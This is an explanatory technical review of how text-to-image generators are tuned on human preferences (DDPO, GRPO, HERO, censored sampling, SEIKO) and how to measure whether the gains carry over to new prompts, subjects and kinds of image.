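# Do image generators trained on human preferences generalise them to new prompts and kinds of image?

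## Preference training of image generators, and what counts as generalising

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of captioned images, which teaches it what things look like but not which pictures people would choose. Many then train it further on human preferences. This stage uses a limited set of prompts, sometimes only a few dozen, but users later enter almost anything. Preference training generalises if the improvement learned on the training prompts also appears on other prompts, subjects and kinds of picture.

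Generalisation matters most for high-level preferences, those for qualities people want in an image whatever its subject, such as beauty, safety or fidelity to the prompt. Someone who likes well-composed pictures of dogs presumably wants well-composed pictures of bridges too, and nobody can collect judgements on every subject.

### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models. Both turn random noise into an image over many small steps, guided by the prompt. To train a diffusion model, engineers add more and more noise to a real image until nothing of it remains. The network learns to reverse this process by predicting the noise from the noisy image, the step number and the caption. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing part of the predicted noise each time. Black, Janner and colleagues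 (2023) used 50 steps per picture in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, adding a little fresh randomness along the way.

Flow matching uses a simpler path. The training material is a plain mixture of image and noise,

(1 − t) × image + t × noise,

with t running from 0 (all image) to 1 (all noise). The network learns the velocity of this mixture, which is noise minus image, and generation follows that velocity backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. In the usual form no chance enters after the starting noise. Reinforcement learning, however, works by trying variations and keeping what scores well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore injected randomness into the steps during training, in a form that leaves the overall distribution of images at each step unchanged.

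An image generator uses the same weights (the network's adjustable numbers) for every prompt and every starting noise. Changing the weights to suit one prompt can therefore alter the pictures for all the others, for better or worse.

### From base model to tuned model

The base model is the generator before preference training, and the tuned model is the generator afterwards. The training is based on preference signals, each of which is a single human judgement, such as a choice between two images, a rating, or a good/bad label. People judge too slowly to score every image produced during training, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict which images people prefer. The reward model outputs a number called the reward, and developers then train the generator to increase it.

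Several algorithms can train image generators on human preferences. Black and colleagues introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), a reinforcement-learning method that treats each denoising step as an action. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Liu and colleagues brought to flow matching, samples several outputs for the same prompt, compares their rewards, and shifts the model towards the better ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reinforcement-learning loop.

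One of the DDPO experiments shows why generalisation is hard to judge by eye. Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on prompts naming 45 common animals, using as the reward the LAION aesthetics predictor, a small model trained on 176,000 human ratings of images. Tuning changed the output from naturalistic animals to artistic drawings of them, although the prompts did not specify drawings. The highest-rated images in the predictor's training data are mostly artwork. The model may therefore have learned something about beauty, or a drawing style that happens to score well, and pictures of the same 45 animals cannot show which.

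Some researchers compute the reward by rule instead of from human judgements, for instance by checking whether an object detector finds the requested number of giraffes. Transfer is easier to measure with such a reward, but the reward concerns something closer to fact than to taste, so the results support conclusions about human preferences only by analogy.

### Turning a reward difference into a probability

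A reward model needs some link between its numbers and the choices people make. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard tool of statistics for paired comparisons. If image A has reward r(A) and image B has reward r(B), the chance that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two images with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring image's chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, so the lower-scoring image should still be chosen roughly one time in four. If they differ by 3, the higher-scoring image's chance is about 95%.

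In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained their reward model with an equivalent formula, exp(r(A)) divided by the sum of exp(r(A)) and exp(r(B)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the line above. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible, with a tie counting as half a vote for each image.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. People in these datasets compare images made for the same prompt. Their comparisons can support a claim that one image of a castle is better than another, but do not by themselves settle whether a castle image with a reward of 22 is better than a cat image with a reward of 21. It is therefore unwise to compare raw rewards across prompts.

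### Scorers and prompt sets

Studies reuse the same few scorers, often as the reward in one experiment and the test in another. Most of these scorers start from CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into a shared space so that a picture lies near its description.

PickScore is the reward model from *Pick-a-Pic*. Kirstain and colleagues built a web application where people typed their own prompts and chose between two generated images, then fine-tuned CLIP on more than half a million of these choices. On prompts not used in training, PickScore predicted the user's choice with 70.5% accuracy. Human annotators, who did not know what the user had in mind, reached 68.0%, and random guessing scored 56.8% (the measure gives half credit for some ties).

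The Human Preference Score, or HPS, belongs to the same family. *Human Preference Score* (2023) defines it as 100 times the cosine similarity between image and prompt in a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) enlarged the data to 798,090 choices. Because a reward model can itself fail to generalise, they also tested the scorer on pictures from five generators whose pictures were not in its training data. *HPSv3* (2025) presents a further version. *ImageReward* (2023) describes another common reward model, trained on 136,892 compared pairs over 8,878 prompts.

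*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests whether a picture contains what the prompt requested. Its prompts are templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]", filled with common objects, colours, numbers and positions. They cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and two objects with a colour each. An object detector finds the objects, CLIP classifies their colours, and the picture passes only if everything matches the prompt. These verdicts agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

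T2I-CompBench is broader. *T2I-CompBench++* (2023) describes its enlarged version, which has 8,000 prompts in eight groups, including colour, shape, texture, number and spatial relations. Each group has 700 prompts for training and 300 for testing. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) introduces PartiPrompts, a list of 1,600 varied English prompts, each labelled with a broad category and the aspect that makes it difficult.

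### Six kinds of novelty

Papers often report that a tuned model "generalises" without stating what was new in the test. At least six things can be new, and success with one implies little about the others.

- New random noise. The prompt is one from training and only the starting noise differs. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, tested their tuned models in this way when they generated five images for each animal prompt and averaged the rewards. It is the least demanding test, and it supplies the training-style score with which to compare the others.

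- New wording. The request stays the same and the phrasing changes. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT turn a user's string of fragments about the "queen goddess isis", full of artists' names and style words, into one clear sentence about a regal Egyptian goddess. (The rewriting also dropped some requests for a style, so even this pair differs in more than wording.) A merely reordered prompt hardly counts as new: Liu and colleagues treated "a photo of A and B" and "a photo of B and A" as identical when they kept test prompts out of training.

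- New subject. The model draws something absent from preference training, though almost certainly present in the original captioned images. Black and colleagues tuned on 45 animals and then asked for others, such as a capybara, and for household objects such as a toaster.

- New task. The prompt makes a different sort of demand. Liu and colleagues tuned a model on GenEval-style prompts, which concern the number, colour and position of objects, and then tested it on the texture and shape prompts of T2I-CompBench++.

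- New visual domain. The kind of image changes, say from photographs to paintings. Wu and colleagues sorted their test prompts into animation, concept art, painting and photo, and a developer could tune on the photo prompts and test on the paintings. Every GenEval prompt, by contrast, begins with "a photo of", so a high GenEval score is no evidence about paintings. The instrument can fail here as well: Ghosh and colleagues found that their detector does worse on clip art and other simple artistic renderings.

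- New evaluator. The images stay exactly as they are and a different judge scores them. When Ren and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 to raise its HPS v2 reward, that reward rose from 27.51 to 28.03, while the LAION aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.45, below the untuned model.

A new evaluator differs from the other five because it tests whether the gain is real, rather than how widely it generalises. Without one, an experiment cannot easily detect over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. Recent studies often include a second judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports scores from GenEval 2's official judge, a model that answers questions about each image, and from an unrelated, larger model that answers the same questions. Even when two such judges agree, people may not agree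 with them, since both models may make the same mistakes.

Many experiments change several things at once between training and testing. Ren and colleagues tuned a model on the 45 animal prompts and tested it on 500 complex prompts from Pick-a-Pic, among them a steel robot swimming in a pool and a fantasy castle on a hilltop. The test prompts differ from the training prompts in subject, wording and often visual domain. A gain on them is evidence of broad transfer, but if the gain is smaller than on the training prompts, the experiment does not show which difference was responsible.

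### Retained gain

A held-out prompt is one that developers keep out of preference training and use to test the tuned model. To compare experiments it helps to have a single figure for how much of the improvement survives on such prompts. Retained gain is the tuned model's improvement over the base model on new prompts, divided by its improvement on training-style prompts:

retained gain = (tuned − base, on new prompts) / (tuned − base, on training-style prompts).

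In an invented example, a scorer rates images from 1 to 10. On training-style prompts, the base model averages 5.0 and the tuned model 6.0, a gain of 1.0. On new prompts, the base model averages 4.6 and the tuned model 5.2, a gain of 0.6. The retained gain is 0.6 / 1.0, or 60%. A value of 0 would mean that none of the gain carried over to new prompts, and a negative value would mean that tuning made the images for those prompts worse.

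The calculation needs four scores, and researchers are most tempted to leave out the base model's score on the new prompts. Without it, nobody can separate the effect of tuning from the difficulty of the prompts. In an experiment by Ren and colleagues, the base model averaged 0.65 on animals and −0.04 on complex prompts, while their best variant, tuned to raise ImageReward, averaged 1.26 and 0.25. Tuning therefore added 0.61 on animals and 0.29 on complex prompts, a retained gain of about 48%. Comparing only the tuned scores would make the loss look much larger. Conversely, if the new prompts are easy, a tuned model can score well on them even if tuning added nothing.

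The ratio also doesn't show how large the gains are. Ren and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, step-aware preference optimization, using the LAION aesthetic score. The earlier method gained 0.10 on both animals and complex prompts, a ratio of 100%. Their own best variant gained 1.17 on animals and 0.76 on complex prompts, a ratio of only 65%, yet its pictures scored 6.45 on the complex prompts, against 5.79 for the earlier method. When the denominator is as small as 0.10, ordinary sampling error could also change the ratio considerably.

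The ratio of two gains is meaningless if they are measured on different scales. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval-style prompts raised its GenEval accuracy from 0.63 to 0.95, and its PickScore on another prompt set from 22.34 to 22.37. The second gain is about 9% of the first, but this doesn't show that 9% of the improvement carried over, because GenEval accuracy is a share of correct pictures and PickScore is a reward. Comparing gains requires using the same scorer for both tests, and even then a point may be harder to gain on one set of prompts than on the other.

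Scores near their ceiling also distort the retained gain. Tuning raised the same base model's accuracy on single objects from 98% to 100%, a gain of 2 points. In a separate run, Liu and colleagues kept 20 classes of object out of training, and accuracy on single objects from those classes rose from 96% to 100%, a gain of 4 points. Dividing the second gain by the first would give a retained gain of 200%, which reflects only how little room each score had to rise.

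GenEval as a whole is approaching this state. The best model that Ghosh and colleagues tested in 2023 scored 61%. *EPIC* (2026), which reports 90% for its own method, calls the benchmark substantially saturated and relies on its successor, GenEval 2. GPT-5.5 also judged some pictures correct that the original detector had marked wrong. When a generator already scores above 90%, some of its remaining "errors" are therefore probably the detector's mistakes, and a tuned model that removes them may have learned to satisfy the detector rather than to follow the prompt.

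## How a few human judgements are turned into a reward

A developer may want a generator to follow a preference that no existing reward model covers, but have only a few hundred human judgements to train it with, perhaps all on pictures for a single prompt. If the tuned model then does better on other prompts, the improvement must come from those judgements, from abilities the base model already had, or from judgements that other people made earlier for another purpose. Claims about training with little feedback often don't distinguish between these sources.

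### Three ways of counting judgements

Researchers use the word "feedback" for at least three quantities:

- New human labels are judgements that people make for the experiment itself, usually on pictures the generator has just produced.
- Labels already spent are the judgements that went into a pretrained reward model before the experiment began. They cost the experimenter nothing, but the reward could not exist without them.
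- Automatic reward queries are the occasions on which a reward model scores a picture. They cost computing time but no human time.

The animal experiment by Black and colleagues used no new human labels. Its reward was the LAION aesthetics predictor, which depends on existing human ratings, though it is unclear how many. Black and colleagues gave the number as 176,000. Those ratings come from EleutherAI's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, a collection of AI-generated images that users scored from 1 to 10. LAION, the organisation that built the predictor, lists them as only one part of the data it gathered for the second version, along with 15,000 rated logos and 250,000 photographs, most of them rated several times. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, put the total at more than 400,000, which fits the three parts combined.

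A scorer can be trained on much less data. LAION trained an earlier model on 4,000 images that people had rated from 0 to 10 for how good they looked. It was a linear model on top of CLIP, which already represented each image as a list of useful numbers, so training only had to set the weight of each number.

A reward model soon scores more pictures than people could practically judge. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) generated 432 pairs of pictures in each training round for up to 1,000 rounds, and a reward model scored every picture. When one of the researchers judged pairs by eye instead, 3,200 pairs took about four hours, or 4.5 seconds each. At that pace, the 432,000 pairs from 1,000 rounds would take 540 hours.

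All three totals leave out how many different prompts the judgements cover, which matters at least as much for generalisation. Five hundred labels on pictures of one blue rose may show clearly what a person wants from those pictures, but they give no direct evidence of what that person wants from pictures of anything else.

### From good, bad and best to a number

*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected all the labels for a task on a single prompt. It tunes Stable Diffusion v1.5 in rounds. In each round, the model makes a batch of pictures, a person judges them, and the program updates the model's weights before the next round. Most tasks had eight rounds of 64 pictures, or 512 labels.

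In each round the person marks every picture as good or bad and then picks the best of the good ones. For the prompt "photo of one blue rose in a vase", a good picture must show a single rose, and it must be blue and in a vase. The raters needed about half a second for each good/bad decision and a few seconds to choose the best picture. The 512 labels therefore took roughly five minutes of a person's attention, not counting time spent waiting for the computer.

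HERO uses the labels "good" and "bad" to train a small network that grades the pictures within each group. The simplest reward, 1 for a good picture and 0 for a bad one, would give all pictures in a group the same score, so a picture that only just failed would score no higher than any other bad one.

The network's input is the picture's latent, the compressed form that Stable Diffusion denoises before a decoder turns it into pixels. Three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer convert the latent into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. Training arranges the embeddings so that good pictures lie close to the best one and bad pictures lie further away. This is a form of contrastive learning, in which a network learns by comparing examples.

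Closeness here means cosine similarity, written S. It is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each combination of a good and a bad picture, training tries to reduce

loss = max(0, S(best, bad) − S(best, good) + 0.5).

The loss reaches zero once the good picture is more similar to the best one than the bad picture is, by a margin of at least 0.5. If the similarities are 0.9 for the good picture and 0.2 for the bad one, nothing needs to change. If they are 0.9 and 0.7, the loss is 0.3, and training pulls the two apart. (Hiranaka and colleagues print the two similarities in the opposite order, which would drive good pictures away from the best one. The rest of their description fits the order given here.)

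The reward for a picture is then its similarity to the best picture of the round. Writing E for the embedding,

reward = E(picture) · E(best) / (length of E(picture) × length of E(best)).

DDPO uses the reward to make high-scoring pictures more likely. HERO retrains the embedding on each new round of labels and takes a new best picture each time, so the reward changes during training.

HERO also stores and reuses the random noise from which each good picture started. After the first round, half the new pictures start from noise near that of the best picture, and the other half start from noise near that of one of the good pictures. The program makes this new noise by adding a small random change, with variance 0.1, to the stored noise, which has a variance of about 1. The correlation between the new noise and the stored noise is therefore about 0.95 (1 divided by the square root of 1.1),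 compared with about 0 for two unrelated noises. Reusing noise gives the person more good pictures to choose from and speeds up training.

A few hundred labels on one prompt are consistent with many different preferences. If most of the good rose pictures happened to have dark backgrounds and most of the bad ones light backgrounds, the labels would fit a preference for dark backgrounds as well as one for single blue roses, and the embedding could learn to reward either. Because the reward measures similarity to one best picture, pictures with a similarly shaped vase may also score higher, unless the embedding has learned to ignore vase shape from enough good pictures with different vases. This may do no harm on the training prompt, but on another prompt the generator could reproduce an accidental feature of the best picture where nobody wants it.

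HERO's reward, however, never has to score pictures for a new prompt. HERO uses the embedding only during training. Afterwards, a user needs only the tuned weights, and can optionally use the stored noise.

### What the labels achieved on the training prompts

Hands were the hardest test. The prompt was "1 hand", and a good picture had to show exactly five fingers, one of them a thumb, in a physically possible pose. Only 11.9% of the base model's pictures met this standard. After nine rounds of 128 pictures each, or 1,152 labels in total, Hiranaka and colleagues counted normal hands in 34.2% of pictures.

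Hiranaka and colleagues compared HERO with D3PO, which Yang and colleagues published in 2024. D3PO adapts direct preference optimization to diffusion models and trains directly on people's judgements of newly generated pictures, without a reward model. It reached 33.3% after about 5,000 labels. HERO needed fewer than a quarter as many labels for about the same result. HERO also requires people to choose the best picture, which Hiranaka and colleagues estimated takes at most as much effort as 180 more labels. Counting all 180, D3PO needed about 3.8 times as many labels as HERO, instead of about 4.3 times.

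The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the D3PO figure comes from that method's own paper and different people probably decided what counted as a normal hand. Both methods left about two thirds of the hands deformed.

On four other prompts, Hiranaka and colleagues compared HERO with several approaches that need fewer new human labels. One had GPT-4 rewrite the prompt in more detail. Another was DreamBooth, which tunes a generator on a handful of example pictures, in this case the four that a rater liked best in the first batch. They also ran DDPO with PickScore as the reward, which needs no new labels but relies on more than half a million collected earlier. The table gives the share of successful pictures.

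| Method | Human input for the task | Blue rose | Black cat in a box | Narcissus by a spring | Mountains from a train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 35.4% | 42.2% | 40.6% | 41.2% |
| Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | none | 47.9% | 36.5% | 27.6% | 93.8% |
| DreamBooth | four chosen pictures | 47.9% | 45.3% | 85.4% | 92.2% |
| DDPO with PickScore | none | 71.0% | 55.5% | 61.5% | 37.5% |
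| HERO | 512 labels | 80.7% | 75.0% | 91.2% | 99.5% |

HERO came first on every prompt, though not always by much. Rewriting the mountain prompt achieved most of the improvement without any labels. DreamBooth's results also depend heavily on how its prompts are worded. In a separate test on the narcissus task, six of eight wordings gave success rates above 90%, about the same as HERO. The advantage of the 512 labels is clearest for the rose and the cat, where success depends on number, colour or physical plausibility. Results on these two tasks also varied most between the three raters, with standard deviations of 11.5 and 13.0 percentage points.

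PickScore, which draws on a large store of old labels, helped considerably on three prompts but left the model slightly worse than before on the mountain prompt. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people generally prefer a landscape without a window frame in the way, while this prompt requires one. A reward model trained on other people's choices may therefore steer the generator away from what one person wants in a particular picture, however many choices it was trained on.

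Hiranaka and colleagues tested which parts of HERO mattered by repeating the narcissus task with parts removed and judging 200 pictures from each version. The base model succeeded 40% of the time. Using the good/bad labels directly as rewards of 1 and 0 raised this to 78%, and the full method raised it to 91%. Rewarding similarity to the average good picture, instead of to the best one, gave 82%. Skipping the trained embedding and comparing the latents directly gave 76%.

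The gap between 91% and 78% is too large to be explained by the choice of 200 pictures, but it comes from a single task, and another set of labels might have produced a different gap. The binary reward achieved 38 of the 51 points gained with the graded reward, so much of the benefit came from having a person judge the model's own pictures, training on those judgements, and starting new pictures from noise that had already worked.

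### Did the preference carry over to other prompts?

In the larger of two transfer tests, Hiranaka and colleagues used about 500 labels to train the model to avoid nudity on the single prompt "sexy". They then generated pictures for 14 other suggestive prompts from D3PO's safety experiment, including "sexy pose", "whispers of desire", "artistic body" and "seductive grace". The share of safe pictures rose from 57.5% with the base model to 87.0% with HERO.

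The other test concerned taste. Two people each trained their own model on the prompt "beautiful mountains viewed from a train window". One preferred green scenery and the other preferred snow, although the prompt asked for neither. Each model then made pictures for "hiker watching beautiful mountains from the top of a hill". In the pictures that Hiranaka and colleagues show, one model's mountains are green and the other's are snowy. They don't report how often this happened, and a base model also draws green or snowy mountains some of the time, so a few examples don't establish how strongly the preferences carried over. The difference between the two models is still some evidence that they did, because a habit of the base model would have affected both in the same way.

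In both tests, the new prompts were close to the training prompt. One of the 14 safety prompts contains the training word itself, and the rest are short phrases with similar associations. Both mountain prompts contain the words "beautiful mountains". The tests cover new wording and, to a modest extent, new subjects. They do not show whether a model that learned to avoid nudity for "sexy" would also avoid it for a prompt about a beach or a classical statue, or whether pictures for harmless prompts changed too. Hiranaka and colleagues do not report the safe-image rate for "sexy" before and after training, so readers cannot calculate how much of the gain carried over to the new prompts.

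A more serious difficulty is that the tuned models did not start from fresh noise. In both tests, Hiranaka and colleagues used the tuned weights together with the noise they had stored during training. Two things therefore changed at once between the base model and HERO, and the safety test fills only two of the four cells needed to separate them:

| | Fresh noise | Stored noise |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights | 57.5% safe | not reported |
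| Tuned weights | not reported | 87.0% safe |

If the base model reached, say, 80% with the stored noise, the new weights would add only 7 points. If it stayed at 57.5%, the noise would have no effect on its own, though it might still help in combination with the new weights. The most useful missing figure is the score for tuned weights with fresh noise, since users of a tuned model normally start from fresh noise.

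HERO reuses starting noise because pictures made from it tend to suit the rater better than pictures made from new random noise. McAllister and colleagues also found that two pictures made from the same starting noise mostly share their layout and content, even with some randomness added along the way. Noise that produced a distant, fully clothed figure for "sexy" might well produce a similar one for "sexy pose". But HERO adds fresh randomness at every denoising step, which weakens the link between the starting noise and the finished picture. Hiranaka and colleagues argue mathematically that some dependence remains when the number of steps is finite, though they do not show how much.

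Their paper includes one comparison with random noise, made during training on the black-cat prompt. Success was highest when half the pictures started near the best noise. When every picture started near it, success averaged 70.8% at the end of training. The paper states that success "does not grow significantly slower" with random noise, but presents this as evidence that the stored noise helps. The context suggests that random noise did worse, in which case the stored noise contributes to HERO's success at least on the training prompt. Either way, the comparison doesn't settle the transfer question, because it involved no new prompt.

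The success rates on the training prompts also mix the effect of the trained weights with that of the stored noise. For the four tasks in the table, raters judged HERO on pictures from the final round, which started near stored noise. This hardly matters to someone who only wants better pictures of one blue rose, since stored noise is a legitimate part of the method, but it does matter for any claim that the model has learned a preference it can apply elsewhere.

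Hiranaka and colleagues write that preferences and general concepts can carry over to related prompts "in some cases". Their results support this for the complete system of tuned weights and stored noise, but do not yet support the claim that the weights learned a general notion of safety from 500 labels on one prompt.

### Steering the pictures without changing the weights

In *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023) avoided the question of what the weights have learned by leaving them unchanged. They used a small reward model to steer an existing generator away from a particular fault while it made each picture.

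The reward r(x) is the estimated probability that a person would call picture x good. If p(x) is the chance that the unmodified generator produces x, the aim is to sample pictures in proportion to

p(x) × r(x).

With a perfect reward model, bad pictures would have r = 0 and never be generated, while good ones would keep their relative frequencies. In practice, the program calculates at each denoising step which small change to the picture would raise log r, and adjusts the predicted noise accordingly.

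In one experiment the generator made pictures of churches, 11.4% of which carried a stock-photo watermark. Three minutes of labelling produced 30 examples with watermarks and many more without. Yoon and colleagues trained five reward models, each on the same 30 watermarked pictures and its own random selection of 30 clean ones. They multiplied the models' outputs, so one low score was enough to make the whole reward low. Together with a technique that repeats parts of the denoising, this cut the share of watermarked pictures to 0.76%. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, about 100 labels reduced the share of sevens with a crossbar from 11.9% to 0.42%.

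When there are few examples of a fault, the way the reward model combines them can matter more than the total number of labels. With a single reward model trained on 30 watermarked and 30 clean pictures, 3.02% of the output still had watermarks. Training a single model on all the data, which included five times as many clean pictures, left watermarks on 3.84%. Using five models on the same data reduced this to 1.36%, before the additional denoising technique was applied.

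The church reward models also relied on earlier labels. They started from ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Those labels name objects and express no preferences, but training on them gave the network visual features it could not have learned from 30 watermarked pictures. Yoon and colleagues found this starting point essential for their more complex tasks.

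Neither the church generator nor the digit generator takes a text prompt, so these two experiments cannot show transfer to new prompts. In a text-to-image system, the method would also transfer differently from HERO, because its reward model has to judge every new picture while the generator is making it. A watermark looks much the same on a church and on a bridge, so a watermark detector may still work well on new kinds of image. A reward model for beauty trained on a hundred pictures of churches would be much more likely to misjudge portraits.

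### Choosing which pictures to judge

Uehara and colleagues' method for scarce feedback, SEIKO, tries to use each judgement where it will be most informative. In each round, it collects scores for new pictures from the current generator, adds them to its data, and trains a reward model, along with an estimate of how uncertain that model is about any given picture. It then tunes the generator to raise the sum of the predicted reward and the uncertainty, without requesting more scores. Including the uncertainty encourages the generator to try unfamiliar kinds of picture that might turn out well.

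Two penalties keep the search within reasonable limits. One grows as the generator moves away from the base model, with strength α, and the other grows as it moves away from the previous round's model, with strength β. Uehara and colleagues show that the ideal result of a round produces a picture x with probability proportional to

exp((predicted reward + uncertainty) / (α + β)) × p_previous(x)^(β/(α+β)) × p_base(x)^(α/(α+β)).

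If the base model could never produce a certain picture, p_base(x) is zero, so the whole product is zero and the tuned model cannot produce it either, though it can make rare pictures common. HERO and censored sampling depend on the base model in the same way in practice. Hiranaka and colleagues assume that the base model sometimes produces a good picture, and Yoon and colleagues describe their method as guiding a generator to do what it can already do. This helps to explain how a few hundred labels can be enough, because selecting among existing abilities takes far less information than teaching new ones.

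For images, SEIKO tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with feedback from the LAION aesthetics predictor instead of new human labels. It used 15,360 queries, in four rounds of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192. The best version of SEIKO reached an average of 8.17 (almost exactly the predictor's score). Training one fixed reward model on the same number of scored pictures and then tuning against it gave 7.22, and a standard reinforcement-learning method gave 6.13. Choosing pictures adaptively therefore made much better use of a fixed number of queries.

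How well this would work with people is uncertain, because people, unlike the predictor, do not always give the same picture the same score. Uehara and colleagues allow for noisy feedback in their mathematics. They prove that, with a linear reward model, the average shortfall from the best achievable result shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. But the theorem compares models by one reward over one set of possible designs, and it does not include prompts. The main table of image results gives one average score per method, with no separate score for new prompts.

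### Live judgements across many prompts

The human trial by McAllister and colleagues is closer to what a test of generalisation needs, because the judgements covered more than one prompt. Their method makes two pictures for the same prompt from the same starting noise, with a little randomness added along the way, so that the pictures differ mainly in detail. It then changes the generator's velocities in the direction

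(reward of B − reward of A) × (picture B − picture A),

after scaling the difference between the pictures to a standard size. If B is better, this points from A towards B. If A is better, the reward difference is negative and the direction reverses. The method needs only to know which picture is better, so a person's choice can replace the reward model altogether.

One of the researchers judged 3,200 pairs in this way over 50 rounds, on prompts from the Human Preference Score v2 data. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The trial used neither a reward model nor stored preference data, so every judgement counts as a new human label. The automatic version would use 3,200 pairs in little more than seven rounds.

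This design avoids two of HERO's difficulties. Each pair starts from fresh noise, so an improvement cannot come from reusing noise that worked before. The two pictures also share most of their content, which should make it less likely that the person's choice is attributed to an irrelevant difference, such as a darker background. But one person, an author of the method, made all the choices, and other people might have chosen differently.

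McAllister and colleagues show the results only as pictures from successive rounds, for prompts such as "A cat floating inside the international space station". They give no score on held-out prompts for this trial. They could easily test this by generating pictures for prompts not used in training with the base and tuned models, both from fresh noise, and having people who took no part in the training choose between them.

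## Why training on some prompts changes the images for others

During training, a reward model scores pictures only for the training prompts. If training on pictures of cats also changes the generator's pictures of wolves, something other than the reward must connect the two. Following a reward from the finished picture back to the generator's weights helps to find that connection.

### From a reward to a change in the weights

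Reinforcement learning makes outputs that scored well more probable. With a diffusion model, nobody can practically calculate the probability of a particular finished picture, because countless paths lead to it from noise. The probability of a single denoising step, however, is easy to calculate. In DDPO, Black and colleagues therefore treat the making of a picture as a series of decisions:

- The state is the prompt c, the step number t and the current noisy picture x_t.
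- The action is the next, slightly cleaner picture, x_{t−1}.
- The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is r(x_0, c), the score of the finished picture.

At each step the network outputs a mean picture μ, and the program adds random noise with a fixed variance σ². The result therefore follows a normal distribution, so its probability has an exact formula. Training adjusts the network to raise J, the average reward over the training prompts and the pictures made for them.

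To raise J, the program needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. Let P be the probability of a whole path from noise to finished picture. J is the sum of P × r over all paths, so its gradient is the sum of (gradient of P) × r. The gradient of P equals P × (gradient of log P), which turns the sum back into an average over paths that the model itself generates:

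gradient of J = average of [ r × gradient of log P ].

P is the probability of the starting noise multiplied by the probabilities of all the steps. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the starting noise does not depend on the weights, so

gradient of J = average of [ r(x_0, c) × sum over t of gradient of log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ].

For a normal distribution, log p is −|x_{t−1} − μ|² / (2σ²) plus a constant. Raising it moves the network's prediction μ towards the picture x_{t−1} that was randomly sampled at that step. A high reward therefore reinforces every random deviation along the path, including those that did not improve the score. Only averaging over many pictures separates the useful deviations from the rest.

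Black and colleagues first adjust each image's reward by subtracting the running average for the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. This compares each cat picture only with other cat pictures.

The gradient formula holds only for pictures made with the current weights, so each batch would normally allow one update. To get four updates from a batch of 256 pictures, Black and colleagues use importance sampling, which corrects for the change in weights with the ratio

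ρ = p_new(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c).

The correction becomes unreliable when ρ is far from 1, so they clip it. With A as the adjusted reward, each step contributes

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A), with ε = 0.0001.

Once a step from a good picture has become 0.01% more likely, it stops affecting the weights until the next batch. If all 50 steps reach that point, the whole path becomes about 0.5% more likely.

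Black and colleagues trained only the U-Net, the network that removes the noise. They froze the text encoder, which turns the prompt into lists of numbers. After training on cats, the encoder therefore still turns the word "wolf" into the same numbers, so any change in the images of wolves must come from how the U-Net responds to those numbers.

Part of that response is common to all prompts. At each step the program runs the U-Net twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and combines the results as

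5 × (prediction with the prompt) − 4 × (prediction with the empty prompt).

This is called classifier-free guidance, and it makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. Black and colleagues trained the combined prediction, so training on a cat prompt can also change the empty-prompt prediction, which contributes to pictures of wolves and toasters too.

### The best answer for each prompt

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, based theirs on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. When they trained on the prompt "A green colored rabbit" without the penalty, the images could come out with over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes.

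For one prompt, the ideal version of this training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new distribution, base distribution),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(p / p_base) over pictures from the new distribution p. Substituting this and collecting the terms gives

−β × average of log [ p(x | c) / (p_base(x | c) × exp(r(x, c) / β)) ].

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between p and the distribution

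p*(x | c) = p_base(x | c) × exp(r(x, c) / β) / Z(c),

where Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so p* is the best possible answer.

Suppose 20% of the base model's cat images look like paintings and the rest look like photographs, and every painting scores 1 point more than every photograph. With β = 0.5, the odds of a painting rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × exp(2), or 1.85, so 65% of the images would be paintings. With a stronger penalty, β = 2, only 29% would be.

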